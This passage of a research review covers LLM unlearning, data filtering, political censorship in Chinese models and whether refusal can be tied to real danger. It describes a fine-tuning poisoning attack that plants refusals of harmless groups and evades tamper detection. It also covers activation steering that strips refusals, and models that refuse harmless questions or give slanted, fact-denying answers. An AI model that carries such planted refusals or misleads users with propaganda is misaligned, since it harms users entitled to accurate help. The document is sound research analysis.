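*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also reports that unlearning reduces risk but may harm performance on science-heavy tasks. The benchmark has 3,000 harmful requests in six fields, including biology, pharmacology and physics, with hazards drawn from official regulations. When ordinary models responded safely, it was usually because their safety training worked, and in only a few cases because they lacked the knowledge. The models still broke the policy often, at rates of 50.3% for GPT-4.1 and 84.9% for DeepSeek-R1, which is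 one reason to consider removing the knowledge itself.

### Taking out what facts have in common

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that most unlearning methods fail because they target representations that are too general. For example, a model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" either by forgetting the fact or by forgetting what a capital is. In a small Llama model, the change they computed to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

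The cause is how training computes changes to the weights. For each layer, the change is roughly the activation entering the layer multiplied by a gradient, which indicates how the layer's output should move. Most of an activation represents things that many sentences share, so the change affects all of those sentences. Lu and colleagues explain over-refusal in a similar way, with refusals spreading between similar prompts.

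CIR removes the shared part before it changes any weights:

1. Run the model on the forget set, and record the activations and gradients at each layer's MLP.
2. Compute the average activation, and then the principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most from text to text.
3. Subtract from each activation whatever lies along the average and the first 24 components. Do the same for the gradients with 36 components.
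4. Compute the weight change from what is left, and repeat, updating the components after each pass through the data.

If *m* is the average scaled to length 1 and the vectors *p*ᵢ are the components, step 3 for an activation *a* is

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *m*) *m*

*a*(pure) = *a*′ − Σ (*a*′ · *p*ᵢ) *p*ᵢ

Suppose two sentences about viruses each have activations with 10 units along a shared direction and 1 unit along a direction of its own, with all three directions at right angles. An ordinary change aimed at the first sentence affects it in proportion to 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101, and the second in proportion to 10 × 10 = 100. After CIR removes the shared direction, these figures fall to 1 and 0. The trainer then needs a larger step to achieve the same forgetting, but that step doesn't affect the second sentence.

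Sondej and Yang tested CIR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a forget set of three short sentences for each WMDP question. They stopped unlearning when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Other methods achieved almost nothing within that limit, so the researchers allowed those a 3% rise. After an attempt to restore the knowledge, CIR's remaining reduction in accuracy was 80 times as large as the best rival's for biology and 30 times for cybersecurity.

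These ratios are so high mainly because the rival's reduction was tiny. Accuracy can't fall much more than 75 percentage points before reaching the level of guessing, so a ratio of 80 means the rival's lasting reduction was less than one point. Still, CIR's forgetting lasted, and the method did much less general damage.

Across 50 runs, forgetting that happened before general performance had dropped by 0.1% usually lasted, while forgetting after that point usually did not. If Sondej and Yang are right, unlearning must be precise to work at all, because damage to shared concepts is easy to undo.

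But a small rise in loss on Wikipedia text is weak evidence about whether the model kept its knowledge of harmless virology. Unlike Ling and colleagues, the researchers did not ask a question about blood cells after a biosecurity prompt, so CIR might also damage knowledge close to the forgotten facts. They also expect CIR to work less well for tendencies such as deceptiveness, because it treats common patterns as irrelevant, and the patterns behind a tendency may be common.

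CIR doesn't use danger to decide what to remove, either. It keeps the rare part of each activation and discards the common part, and activations for the capital of France have a rare part just as those for a fact about pathogens do.

### Biosecurity and Harry Potter

*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that unlearning works on harmless subjects. Experts normally have to build the forget set, but the researchers generated it with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, using only the name of a subject as input.

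The pipeline first generates ten subfields of that subject. For each subfield, it generates 20 points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, or 800 in total. It then writes five textbook chapters per point and keeps the 20,000 longest sentences. Zhu and colleagues ran it on biosecurity, cybersecurity and Harry Potter, and used the resulting sentences with RMU and two other unlearning methods. The table shows RMU on Mistral, an open 7-billion-parameter model that scored 50.2% on a set of school mathematics problems before unlearning.

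| Subject | Accuracy on the subject before | After | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.5% | 30.9% | 47.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 41.5% | 24.4% | 48.7% |
| Harry Potter | 71.7% | 25.4% | 48.9% |

RMU removed knowledge of Harry Potter at least as easily as hazardous knowledge. On a Llama 3 model, the same pipeline reduced accuracy on Harry Potter from 75.6% to 26.2%, but on biosecurity only from 71.0% to 49.2%. The gap may have little to do with danger, because Harry Potter's characters and places have names that appear almost nowhere else, while biosecurity shares its vocabulary with the rest of biology. Hate speech was also easier to isolate in Lee and colleagues' refusal experiments because it was distinctive.

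Removing Harry Potter has an ordinary commercial purpose, since the books are under copyright. The generated textbook worked better than excerpts from the novels, so a trainer doesn't need the original texts. Mistral could also write its own forget sets, which worked as well as GPT-4o-mini's or better. Someone could instead enter the name of a trade union or a protest movement, though a political subject that shares its vocabulary with ordinary news would probably be harder to remove cleanly than Harry Potter.

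### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on text related to biological threats. Its pipeline first checks every document against a list of suspicious terms. Documents with two or fewer of these terms stay in the data, and they made up about 92% of the pretraining documents. A trained classifier then checks the rest and flags the ones to remove.

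Filtering should be cleaner than unlearning near the forgotten subject, because it doesn't add a disruptive signal. Ling and colleagues use the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* and its unfiltered counterpart as a reference for clean removal. On 3,000 harmless questions that followed a WMDP question, RA² came closer to this pair than the other unlearning methods.

How much harmless data is lost depends on how precisely the developer can filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes high-quality document filtering as very effective against chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. But it notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents discards good data too. For example, a filter could remove a long review of vaccine research because of a few paragraphs. Filtering individual tokens can avoid some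 of this loss.

Models trained on proteins instead of ordinary text provide a more direct measurement. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering made ESM3-open, a public protein model, much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly worse for other proteins. Filtering mostly confined the damage to one subject, but it didn't confine it to a hazard, because people who design vaccines and antiviral drugs also need to know what mutations do to viral proteins.

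The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, and apparently more so for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. It lists high costs, filtering errors and harm to data quality as obstacles. If filtering works best on broad domains, developers will find it harder to remove only the dangerous part of one.

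Hacking may be hard to filter out because it draws on general programming skill, which a company selling a coding model can't remove. A model with that skill can work out many attacks that weren't described in its training data. Pathogen work may depend more on specific facts and laboratory experience, so removing text might have a larger effect there.

### Facts with two uses

One advantage of targeting knowledge rather than intent is that experts can list the facts they want removed from a model and test whether they are gone. At least two experts from different organizations checked every WMDP question. Nobody can list intentions this way, and a model can infer them only from the user's words. If a dangerous procedure depends on rare facts with few other uses, removing those facts is more specific than refusal, which also has to cover every way of asking.

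In practice, forget sets cover more than dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues could not publish questions about the most dangerous material without helping attackers, so they wrote questions about knowledge that leads to it, resembles it or forms part of it. These questions seem to be a fair substitute, since models scored about the same on them as on 122 sensitive questions kept private, both before and after unlearning. But unlearning with a public forget set also removes knowledge related to the hazard. Sondej and Yang similarly complain that existing collections for biology and cybersecurity consist mostly of harmless text, though they add that publishing a more exact collection would be a security risk.

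A better forget set would not help with facts that are both dangerous and useful. Viral vectors, for example, are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Several Covid-19 vaccines and some gene therapies use them, but some of the same knowledge could help someone misuse a virus. Li and colleagues acknowledged the subject's medical benefits but included it in WMDP because they thought wide public access would bring little value and could do harm. That is a judgement about who needs the knowledge, and a hospital researcher might weigh it differently.

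The researchers wrote questions to measure dangerous chemical knowledge but did not try to remove it, because they were not sure the benefit outweighed the harm to the model's general abilities. For cybersecurity, they warn that unlearning may hurt defenders as much as attackers, since defenders have to know how attacks work.

Refusal can separate legitimate from harmful uses of the same fact, which removal cannot do. A model that retains information about viral vectors can explain them to a medical student and decline to help with a weapon, even if it sometimes misclassifies a request. If that information has been removed, the model can't help either person. Removal is therefore more specific for facts useful almost only to attackers, but for facts that others also need, it has the same effect as refusing everyone.

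Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to produce both versions from a single training run. During training, its method concentrates the knowledge to be removed in a small set of the model's parameters, which the developer can later delete. The researchers demonstrated this by removing Spanish, and in another experiment the biology in Wikipedia, from models too small for a meaningful WMDP test.

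A developer that offers two versions of a model, one with less knowledge about viruses, no longer has to guess a user's intent from each request, but has to decide in advance whom to trust with the fuller version. A university laboratory can show its credentials, which are better evidence than the wording of a prompt. A student or a scientist without an institution may have no credentials to show, and will then get the restricted version.

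## Do censored models refuse political topics in the way they refuse dangerous ones?

Researchers who want to study the refusal of harmless topics have mostly had to train it into a model themselves. Chinese developers have already done this on a large scale. Many of their models decline harmless questions about Chinese politics as well as requests for help with weapons or fraud. This censorship provides a natural experiment. If refusal depends on danger, political refusals should look different inside the model from refusals of dangerous requests.

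### What Chinese rules require

Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "socialist core values". Its eight entries include inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity, alongside terrorism, violence and pornography. The second group covers nine kinds of discrimination.

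To test refusals, a developer builds one bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in these two groups, and another of at least 500 questions it should answer. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first bank and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second. Questions about separatism and terrorism count equally toward the pass mark.

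The second bank must include at least 20 questions each on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making a model refuse everything about Chinese politics. Like López-Ávila and colleagues' model, the developer's model has to refuse some questions on the subject and answer others.

Neither group mentions biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking, although some requests about them could count as terrorism or illegal content. According to Bit Wise's explainer *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an earlier technical document told developers to watch for such dangers, but the May 2024 draft dropped that passage. CSET (2024) described the draft as focused mainly on content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

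The standard is a recommended one, and the sizes of the question banks come from an appendix that is only for reference, so these figures are not legally binding, though they may bind developers in practice. According to Bit Wise, developers submit their question banks when they apply for a licence, and the authorities also run their own tests. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advises developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97%, because provincial regulators often ask for scores above those in the standard.

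### Detecting a topic is easy

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) divides a model's response to a political question into three stages. In detection, the model's activations distinguish the question from others. In routing, a link learned in training connects what the model has detected to a way of responding. In the output stage, the model can refuse, give a slanted answer or give a factual one. Frank presents the stages as a description of the results and did not trace them through the network.

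The study covers nine open models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters. Eight are from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and OpenBMB, and one is from Microsoft. Frank trained probes on 24 sensitive questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet, and 24 matched questions about other subjects. The probes separated the two sets perfectly at every layer tested in all nine models.

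The probe's perfect accuracy doesn't show that the models have a special detector for forbidden politics. Frank trained the same kind of probe to tell questions about food from questions about technology, and it was also perfect. Even after Frank shuffled the political labels at random, the probe was still perfect on almost every layer of one model.

The reason is simple algebra. A linear probe looks for a list of weights *w* such that

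*x*ᵢ · *w* = *y*ᵢ for every question *i*

where *x*ᵢ is the activation and *y*ᵢ is the label. With 48 questions and activations of 4,096 numbers, that is 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Unless one activation happens to be a combination of the others, a solution exists for any labels, including coin flips. Perfect accuracy on the training questions therefore says almost nothing about what the model represents.

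In a harder test, Frank trained the probe on five political topics and tested it on a sixth. For eight models, the probe got between 93.8% and 100% of the new questions right, while probes trained on shuffled labels got about half right. These scores come from the best layer for each model, which Frank picked after seeing the results. Averaged over the middle layers, the scores for Zhipu's GLM-4 and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini were only 79% and 83%. Still, the models seem to represent something that politically sensitive questions have in common.

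Detecting political content doesn't by itself make a model censor it. Frank separately examined Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, and found that it also represented political content but refused none of the political questions in English and only 6% in Chinese. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that models can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

The language of a question can also change the response. GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 political questions in English, but when asked in Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. These questions are no more dangerous in Chinese than in English. However, Microsoft's model also refused more often in Chinese, so this isn't unique to censored models.

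### Taking the political direction away

To test whether the political direction affects behaviour, Frank changed each activation *h* to

*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*h* · *v*)*v*

where *v* is the difference between average activations on political and control questions, scaled to length 1. Setting *α* to 1 removes the direction exactly. On Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Frank tried values from 2 to 20. Most refusals persisted at 2 and all of them disappeared at 8. At that strength, the activation has −7 times its original amount of *v*, so the experiment is closer to steering hard in the opposite direction than to ablation.

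Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but only 1% of its 96 responses were accurate. Another 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date and 19% were incoherent. For example, it wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and about Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign. Frank concludes that this model stores facts about the events in the same direction that triggers the censorship. A strong push in any direction could also scramble facts, but no response described the wrong event when Frank pushed along a safety direction instead.

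In the other three models, from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Microsoft, the intervention did not produce wrong events. Frank reports that it removed the censorship and let the models answer accurately, but the numbers are small. Out of 32 responses, the number of accurate ones rose from 15 to 17 and the number of evasive ones fell from six to four. These models had refused only two to five of 48 questions, so there was little censorship to remove. Directions for sentiment and formality, and a random direction, changed refusal rates by at most 8.3 percentage points in any of five models.

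Frank's results also depended on the choice of questions. In Qwen3-8B, a direction computed only from questions about Tiananmen ended nearly all refusals on that subject. A direction computed from eight political topics together reduced refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. This model's censorship may therefore be tied more to particular topics than to politics in general.

After the safety direction was removed from Qwen3-8B, 35% of its responses were still refusals and another 23% were evasions. Frank hypothesizes that political refusals share a circuit with refusals of dangerous requests in this model. The results fit partial dependence better than a fully shared circuit, because removing the direction should have ended political refusals if they relied entirely on that circuit.

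### Does a censored question look dangerous?

If a model learned to refuse political questions by treating them as dangerous, its political and safety directions should point the same way. Frank measured the cosine between them, using 120 pairs of harmful and harmless requests to find the safety direction.

| Layers | Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | GLM-4 (Zhipu) |
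|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 8–12 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 15–18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 20–24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 26–30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.07 |

In three of these models, and in Yi, the directions were almost at right angles in every layer. These models seem to represent political topics like Tiananmen differently from dangerous ones like bomb-making. In GLM-4, however, the directions nearly match in the early layers and separate later.

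The figure of 0.93 depends heavily on the prompts used, however. When Frank recomputed the political direction from a broader set of prompts, the cosine at the same depth fell to 0.16, with a margin of error that included zero. Zhipu's model may treat a few narrow topics the way it treats dangerous ones, but there is no good evidence that it treats politics in general that way.

Small samples can also give misleading estimates. Frank first estimated a cosine of 0.83 for Yi from eight pairs of safety requests, but the estimate fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs. By that standard, the angle Khindkar and Povarova measured from ten requests of each type is uncertain too.

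The right angles don't show that political and safety refusals use separate mechanisms, because a general refusal switch with two separate detectors would produce them too. Frank's political direction compares two subjects, whether or not the model refused, and in English the models answered most of the political questions. That direction therefore mainly captures how a model detects politics, just as the safety direction mainly captures how it detects harm. To compare the refusals themselves, a researcher would subtract answered political questions from refused ones. *Refusal Steering*, by García-Ferrero and colleagues, did this, and subtracting the resulting direction also weakened safety refusals in small Qwen models.

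Frank also tried Qwen3-8B's political direction on GLM-4, where it had almost no effect. Separately trained models arrange their activations differently, so the direction would probably have little effect even if both models censored politics in the same way.

### Topic or intensity?

Researchers can also tell the two kinds of refusal apart by how models behave. Frank wrote 32 prompts, covering eight political topics at four levels of intensity from neutral to provocative, and gave every prompt a Western counterpart. The counterpart for Tiananmen is the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio. Frank reports that Chinese models refused some topics even when the question was as mild as "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" Microsoft's model refused only the harsher prompts, such as one that called Xi Jinping a dictator.

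This contrast could serve as a test of whether refusal is bound to danger. Let *R*(*t*, *i*) be the share of requests on topic *t* at level *i* that a model refuses, and let *u* be a comparable topic that nobody has forbidden. Two differences then matter:

intensity effect = *R*(*t*, 4) − *R*(*t*, 1)

topic effect = *R*(*t*, 1) − *R*(*u*, 1)

Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests to make a virus more transmissible, 2% of basic questions about viruses, and 2% of basic questions about volcanoes. Its intensity effect is 93 points and its topic effect is zero. If it instead refused 90% of the basic virus questions, its intensity effect would be 5 points and its topic effect 88. Hazard-specific refusal should produce the first pattern, while a ban on the whole subject would produce the second.

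Frank's evidence for the contrast is thin. It depends on one Western model, which refused none of the political prompts in English when Frank compared the two languages. The Chinese-language set contained only the two harshest levels, so those results can't show refusals rising from mild to harsh prompts. Intensity is also a poor measure of danger. Calling a president a dictator is ruder than asking what happened in 1989, but it doesn't give anyone the means to cause harm. A better test would keep the tone fixed and increase the practical danger of the request.

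To see how common the topic effect is, Frank screened 46 models on the 32 political prompts and their Western counterparts, and got usable results from 38. Four treated the Chinese topics much more restrictively than the Western ones. The gap was 74 percentage points for both Baidu's ERNIE and Qwen3-8B, 38 for Amazon's Nova and 21 for a model from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. For 29 models, including GPT-5.4 and several Claude and Gemini models, the gap was within 10 points in either direction.

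An earlier run with only eight prompts gave very different results. ERNIE seemed to censor the Western topics more, by 50 points, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 showed a gap of 88 points that later shrank to 9. Most of Frank's Chinese-language results come from 16 prompts per model, so they may be similarly unreliable.

### Petitions, strikes and city names

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They drew on research that found Chinese social media censors often left criticism of the government alone but suppressed posts that could help people organise. If models inherited this pattern, they should be more reluctant to help with collective action than with expressing an opinion, even when the action supports the government.

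The researchers used every combination of three features across 18 policy topics, such as a minimum wage or voter identification, for a total of 216 requests (2 × 2 × 3 × 18). The user wants either to organise other people or to work alone on research or writing, and either supports or opposes the government's policy. The setting is China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The actions include petitions, boycotts and one-day strikes, and every request describes them as peaceful and lawful.

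Within each set of three settings, only the names of the cities and the government change, so any difference in refusals must come from the place. The table gives refusal rates in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place | Organising others | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
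| Two small open models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

Kimi K2.6 gave a user a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When researchers changed the city to a Chinese one, it declined and pointed the user towards official channels.

The Chinese models' refusal rate rose more when a request involved organising (27 percentage points on average) than when it opposed the government (15 points). Even among requests that supported the government, the models refused 54% of those that involved organising and 24% of those that involved working alone. Organising a community activity with no political content raised refusals by only 8 points, so organising alone doesn't explain the 27-point increase.

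The Chinese models' refusals complicate the topic-against-intensity test because they are graded on a scale that resembles how threatening an activity might be to the government. A rising refusal rate can show that a model has learned a scale of seriousness, but that scale may reflect danger to a regime instead of danger to people. Whoever runs the test has to define harm in advance and write the requests to fit that definition.

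US models showed a smaller version of the same pattern, almost entirely when the request was set in China. One possible explanation is that they refuse because the user could be arrested. In these models, organising raised refusals by about 7 points when the user supported the government and by about 22 when the user opposed it, as that explanation would predict. The risk of arrest might also explain part of the Chinese models' behaviour, but it doesn't fit well with their frequent refusals to help organise support for the government. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

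The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests to criticise a policy without organising anyone. In a separate test in Chinese, the researchers asked the same models to label how much each request could mobilise people. Three of the four did so without refusing, and correctly labelled solitary criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. So they could distinguish criticism from mobilisation, but did not act on that distinction when deciding whether to refuse. The fourth, Doubao, refused to label 85% of the requests about organising in China.

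Liu and colleagues matched 58 political requests, such as requests for help rigging an election, with 58 non-political harmful ones of similar severity. This revealed much more than comparing overall refusal rates across countries would have. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and US models was 18 points larger for the political requests, but a difference at least that large appeared in about a quarter of the ways to divide the eight models into two groups. The difference also disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

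### Taking the politics out of a prompt

Another way to separate censorship from safety is to remove the politics from a request and see whether the model still refuses it. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) tried this on seven models with 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets the platform had removed or withheld, and half from prompts on subjects sensitive in China, which the researchers adapted to other countries.

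The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the topics of each prompt and insert them into the question "Can you answer questions about...?" Every model refused these questions less often than the original prompts. The refusal rate fell from 37.4% to 7.0% in GPT-4o and from 38.7% to 4.8% in Qwen 2.5 (32B). The researchers count the remaining refusals as censorship, reasoning that naming a topic expresses no harmful intent. By that measure, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was the most censored, with its refusal rate falling only from 25.8% to 11.8%.

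Yadav and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that Llama 3.1 (8B) actively censors. The model outright refused only 3.5% of the rewritten prompts. They report a refusal rate of 26.7%, but that figure leaves out the 87% of responses that were irrelevant or nonsensical.

The rewritten question is also a weak test, because a model can agree to discuss a topic and then refuse the first substantive question about it. The rewriting removes anything else objectionable in the original prompt, such as a call for violence in a tweet, so a fall in refusals doesn't show which part of the prompt caused them.

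In a second experiment, the researchers left the prompts unchanged but erased the information in the models' activations that distinguished political subjects from other taboo ones. Refusal rates fell from 63.1% to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 (8B) and from 21.0% to 9.4% for OLMo, an open American model. This is more direct evidence that political content contributes to refusals, even in models that nobody designed to censor Chinese politics. But the same procedure made Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, fail on every prompt, so damage to the models may explain some of the drop.

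### Finding topics nobody thought to test

All these studies began with a list of sensitive subjects, so they could miss a forbidden topic the researchers had not thought of. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that gathers candidate topics from the model itself, then checks whether the model refuses requests about each one.

They first tried the tool on Tulu 3, an open model whose public safety data covers 36 topics. The tool found 83% of the topics, while asking the model what it won't discuss found 77%. It found all 16 topics related to harm but only 14 of the other 20, which included incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as a person.

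The researchers then compared larger models. They mostly refused the same illegal activities, such as fraud and trafficking, but differed sharply on political subjects. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused every category sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, from Taiwan to the Covid-19 pandemic, while Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered in all of them. DeepSeek had made its model by fine-tuning Llama 3.3, so the political refusals must have come with the extra training, although that doesn't show whether DeepSeek directly trained the model to refuse these subjects or the model generalised from other examples.

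DeepSeek's model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in 96% of its refusals it ended the reasoning as soon as it had begun. Forcing it to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions produced only three refusals, so empty reasoning is mostly a sign of refusal and not its main cause. Empty reasoning also appeared before some short harmless answers and before longer answers that followed the party line.

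Another company, Perplexity, retrained the model to remove the censorship. Rager and colleagues found that the full version refused none of the political categories, but a version compressed to reduce running costs refused ten of them. Perplexity had tested the full version but deployed the compressed one, and has since fixed the problem. The retraining evidently left enough of the old behaviour in place that the small loss of numerical precision from compression brought it back.

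### Answering with a slant

The newest censored models may almost never refuse. Frank gave four of Alibaba's Qwen models the 16 political prompts in Chinese and had Google's Gemini score each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Released | Refusals (of 16) | Average slant of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
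| Qwen3 (8B) | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5 (4B) | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

On the Western counterparts, every model scored about 1. A test that counted only refusals would rate the two newest models as uncensored.

Four models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and Gemini's labels are imperfect. On a related task, Gemini labelled 43 responses as politically evasive, and a human agreed on only 14. But human readers also found party framing in 94% of Qwen2.5's answers in Chinese and 78% of DeepSeek's. By contrast, they judged 88% of the responses from Zhipu's GLM-4 accurate and found no propaganda.

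Liu and colleagues found a milder form of the same behaviour. In Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political responses deflected the request, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Partly for this reason, the gap in outright refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad was 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. The effect of organising was about the same in both languages.

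The Chinese standard gives developers a reason to prefer slanted answers to refusals. A model may refuse at most 5% of the questions in the second bank, some of which concern China's political system and history, and at least 90% of its output must avoid the listed risks. An approved answer helps a model meet both requirements, while a refusal counts toward the 5% limit. Neither Frank nor Liu and colleagues tested whether the rules caused the change.

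Safety training has moved in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues' safe completions replace many refusals with answers that comply with a written policy. Such an answer may protect people or mislead them, depending on the policy, and researchers can't tell which by counting refusals.

### A forbidden topic from a little altered data

People outside governments and large developers can also add a forbidden topic to a model. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) showed that someone who controls a small part of a model's fine-tuning data can make the model refuse questions about a harmless group or subject. The targets were men, gamers, lawyers and the US Democratic Party.

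With 2% of the data altered, Llama 3.1 (8B) refused about 72% of harmless questions about its target, and Llama 2 (7B) refused about 68%. With 12% altered, four older models refused 88% to 91% of such questions on average, but only about 2% of questions on other subjects. Several existing methods for detecting tampered training also failed to identify the altered models.

The effect also appeared in applications. In a medical chatbot with 1% of its data altered, the rate of helpful answers was 23 percentage points lower for patients from a targeted ethnic group than for others. Al Mamun and colleagues point out that 2% is small compared with the whole fine-tuning set, but not compared with the roughly 3% that developers usually devote to safety.

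None of the targets is dangerous, yet the refusals were frequent and narrow. Training them took only a small number of examples, which fits the general-switch hypothesis. The researchers also report that the altered model had a new refusal direction for its target. This could be a new detector connected to the existing refusal machinery, or a separate mechanism. Removing the model's original refusal direction would help distinguish between the two, because refusals about lawyers should then disappear only if they depend on the same machinery as refusals about bombs.

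## Could a refusal method be built that works only for real danger?

Al Mamun and colleagues made models refuse questions about lawyers with the same kind of fine-tuning that developers use to stop models from helping with weapons and fraud. In *Position*, a paper accepted for a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment methods in general, the techniques developers use to make models behave as intended, are "purpose-agnostic tools". The training that keeps a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also keep it from discussing a historical event, and whoever defines the intended behaviour decides what the model refuses.

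Wang and Göksel go further in *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, defining censorship as any intentional suppression of content by a state or a company, so a model that won't help with nerve gas is censored too. They add that censorship isn't always objectionable, so the disagreement is mostly about words. They agree with Ball and Hackemann that the technical mechanisms are much the same whatever the content.

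Ball and Hackemann call the control "misuse" only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression or access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. A ban on discussing lawful strikes would be misuse of the first kind. The second kind depends on what users are told. A commercial rule might count as misuse if the company hid it but not if the company published it and heard complaints, even though nothing inside the model would differ.

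### Where a censor could intervene

Ball and Hackemann compare three points at which a developer can control a model. The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

| | Filtering pretraining data | Training after pretraining | Controls at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pretraining pipeline | Model weights | The running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
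| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Adding one forbidden topic probably takes less effort than the middle column indicates. Kasliwal and colleagues needed about 700 prompts per category, and Al Mamun and colleagues altered 2% of a fine-tuning set. Ball and Hackemann concentrate on governments and the companies that train large models, because people who only fine-tune a model have fewer resources and reach fewer users.

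Run-time controls include filters and system prompts, which are instructions the operator places before a conversation. According to Wang and Göksel, in the months before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI used one sentence in ChatGPT's system prompt to instruct it to refuse general requests about voting procedures, such as how to register. Those questions are harmless, though OpenAI may have worried about misinforming voters. Ball and Hackemann cite journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-Large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had checked the finished text.

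Controls that are easy to apply can have side effects. Elon Musk promised to "fix" answers from the chatbot Grok that he disliked. The changes that followed apparently included a system-prompt instruction to be more "politically incorrect", and they also led Grok to praise Hitler.

### The argument in four steps

The case that no refusal method can be tied to danger goes roughly like this:

1. Refusal training needs labels, meaning something that marks which requests or answers the model should decline.
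2. The labels come from the trainer.
3. Nothing in the procedure checks the labels against real danger.
4. The procedure will therefore attach refusal to whatever the trainer marks, whether or not it is dangerous.

The first step holds if "labels" includes the written rules in deliberative alignment and the forget set in unlearning. But models can also learn to avoid a subject that nobody labelled. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models censored themselves in Simplified Chinese, because Chinese government policy has shaped so much of the available text. This is an exception to step 1, but it doesn't provide a method tied to danger, because nobody checked that text for danger either.

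Step 2 is too simple, because labels can also come from an attacker who tampers with the data, or from an older model when developers train a new one on its output. Wang and Göksel warn that new models can inherit the restrictions of old ones this way. A trainer could also adopt an outside standard, such as the US list of regulated pathogens. Whoever writes the standard then chooses what the model refuses, and a government can list political pamphlets as well as pathogens.

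The third step describes how existing methods work, but other methods could work differently. Some dangers are measurable. A laboratory can test how toxic a compound is, and software can compare a genetic sequence with those of known pathogens. A training procedure could reject any label that failed such a test. This check wouldn't work for fraud or burglary, which have no chemical or genetic signature. Anyone who runs the procedure on their own computers could also delete the check, so it would constrain only people who can't edit the procedure, such as the customers of a company that fine-tunes models to order.

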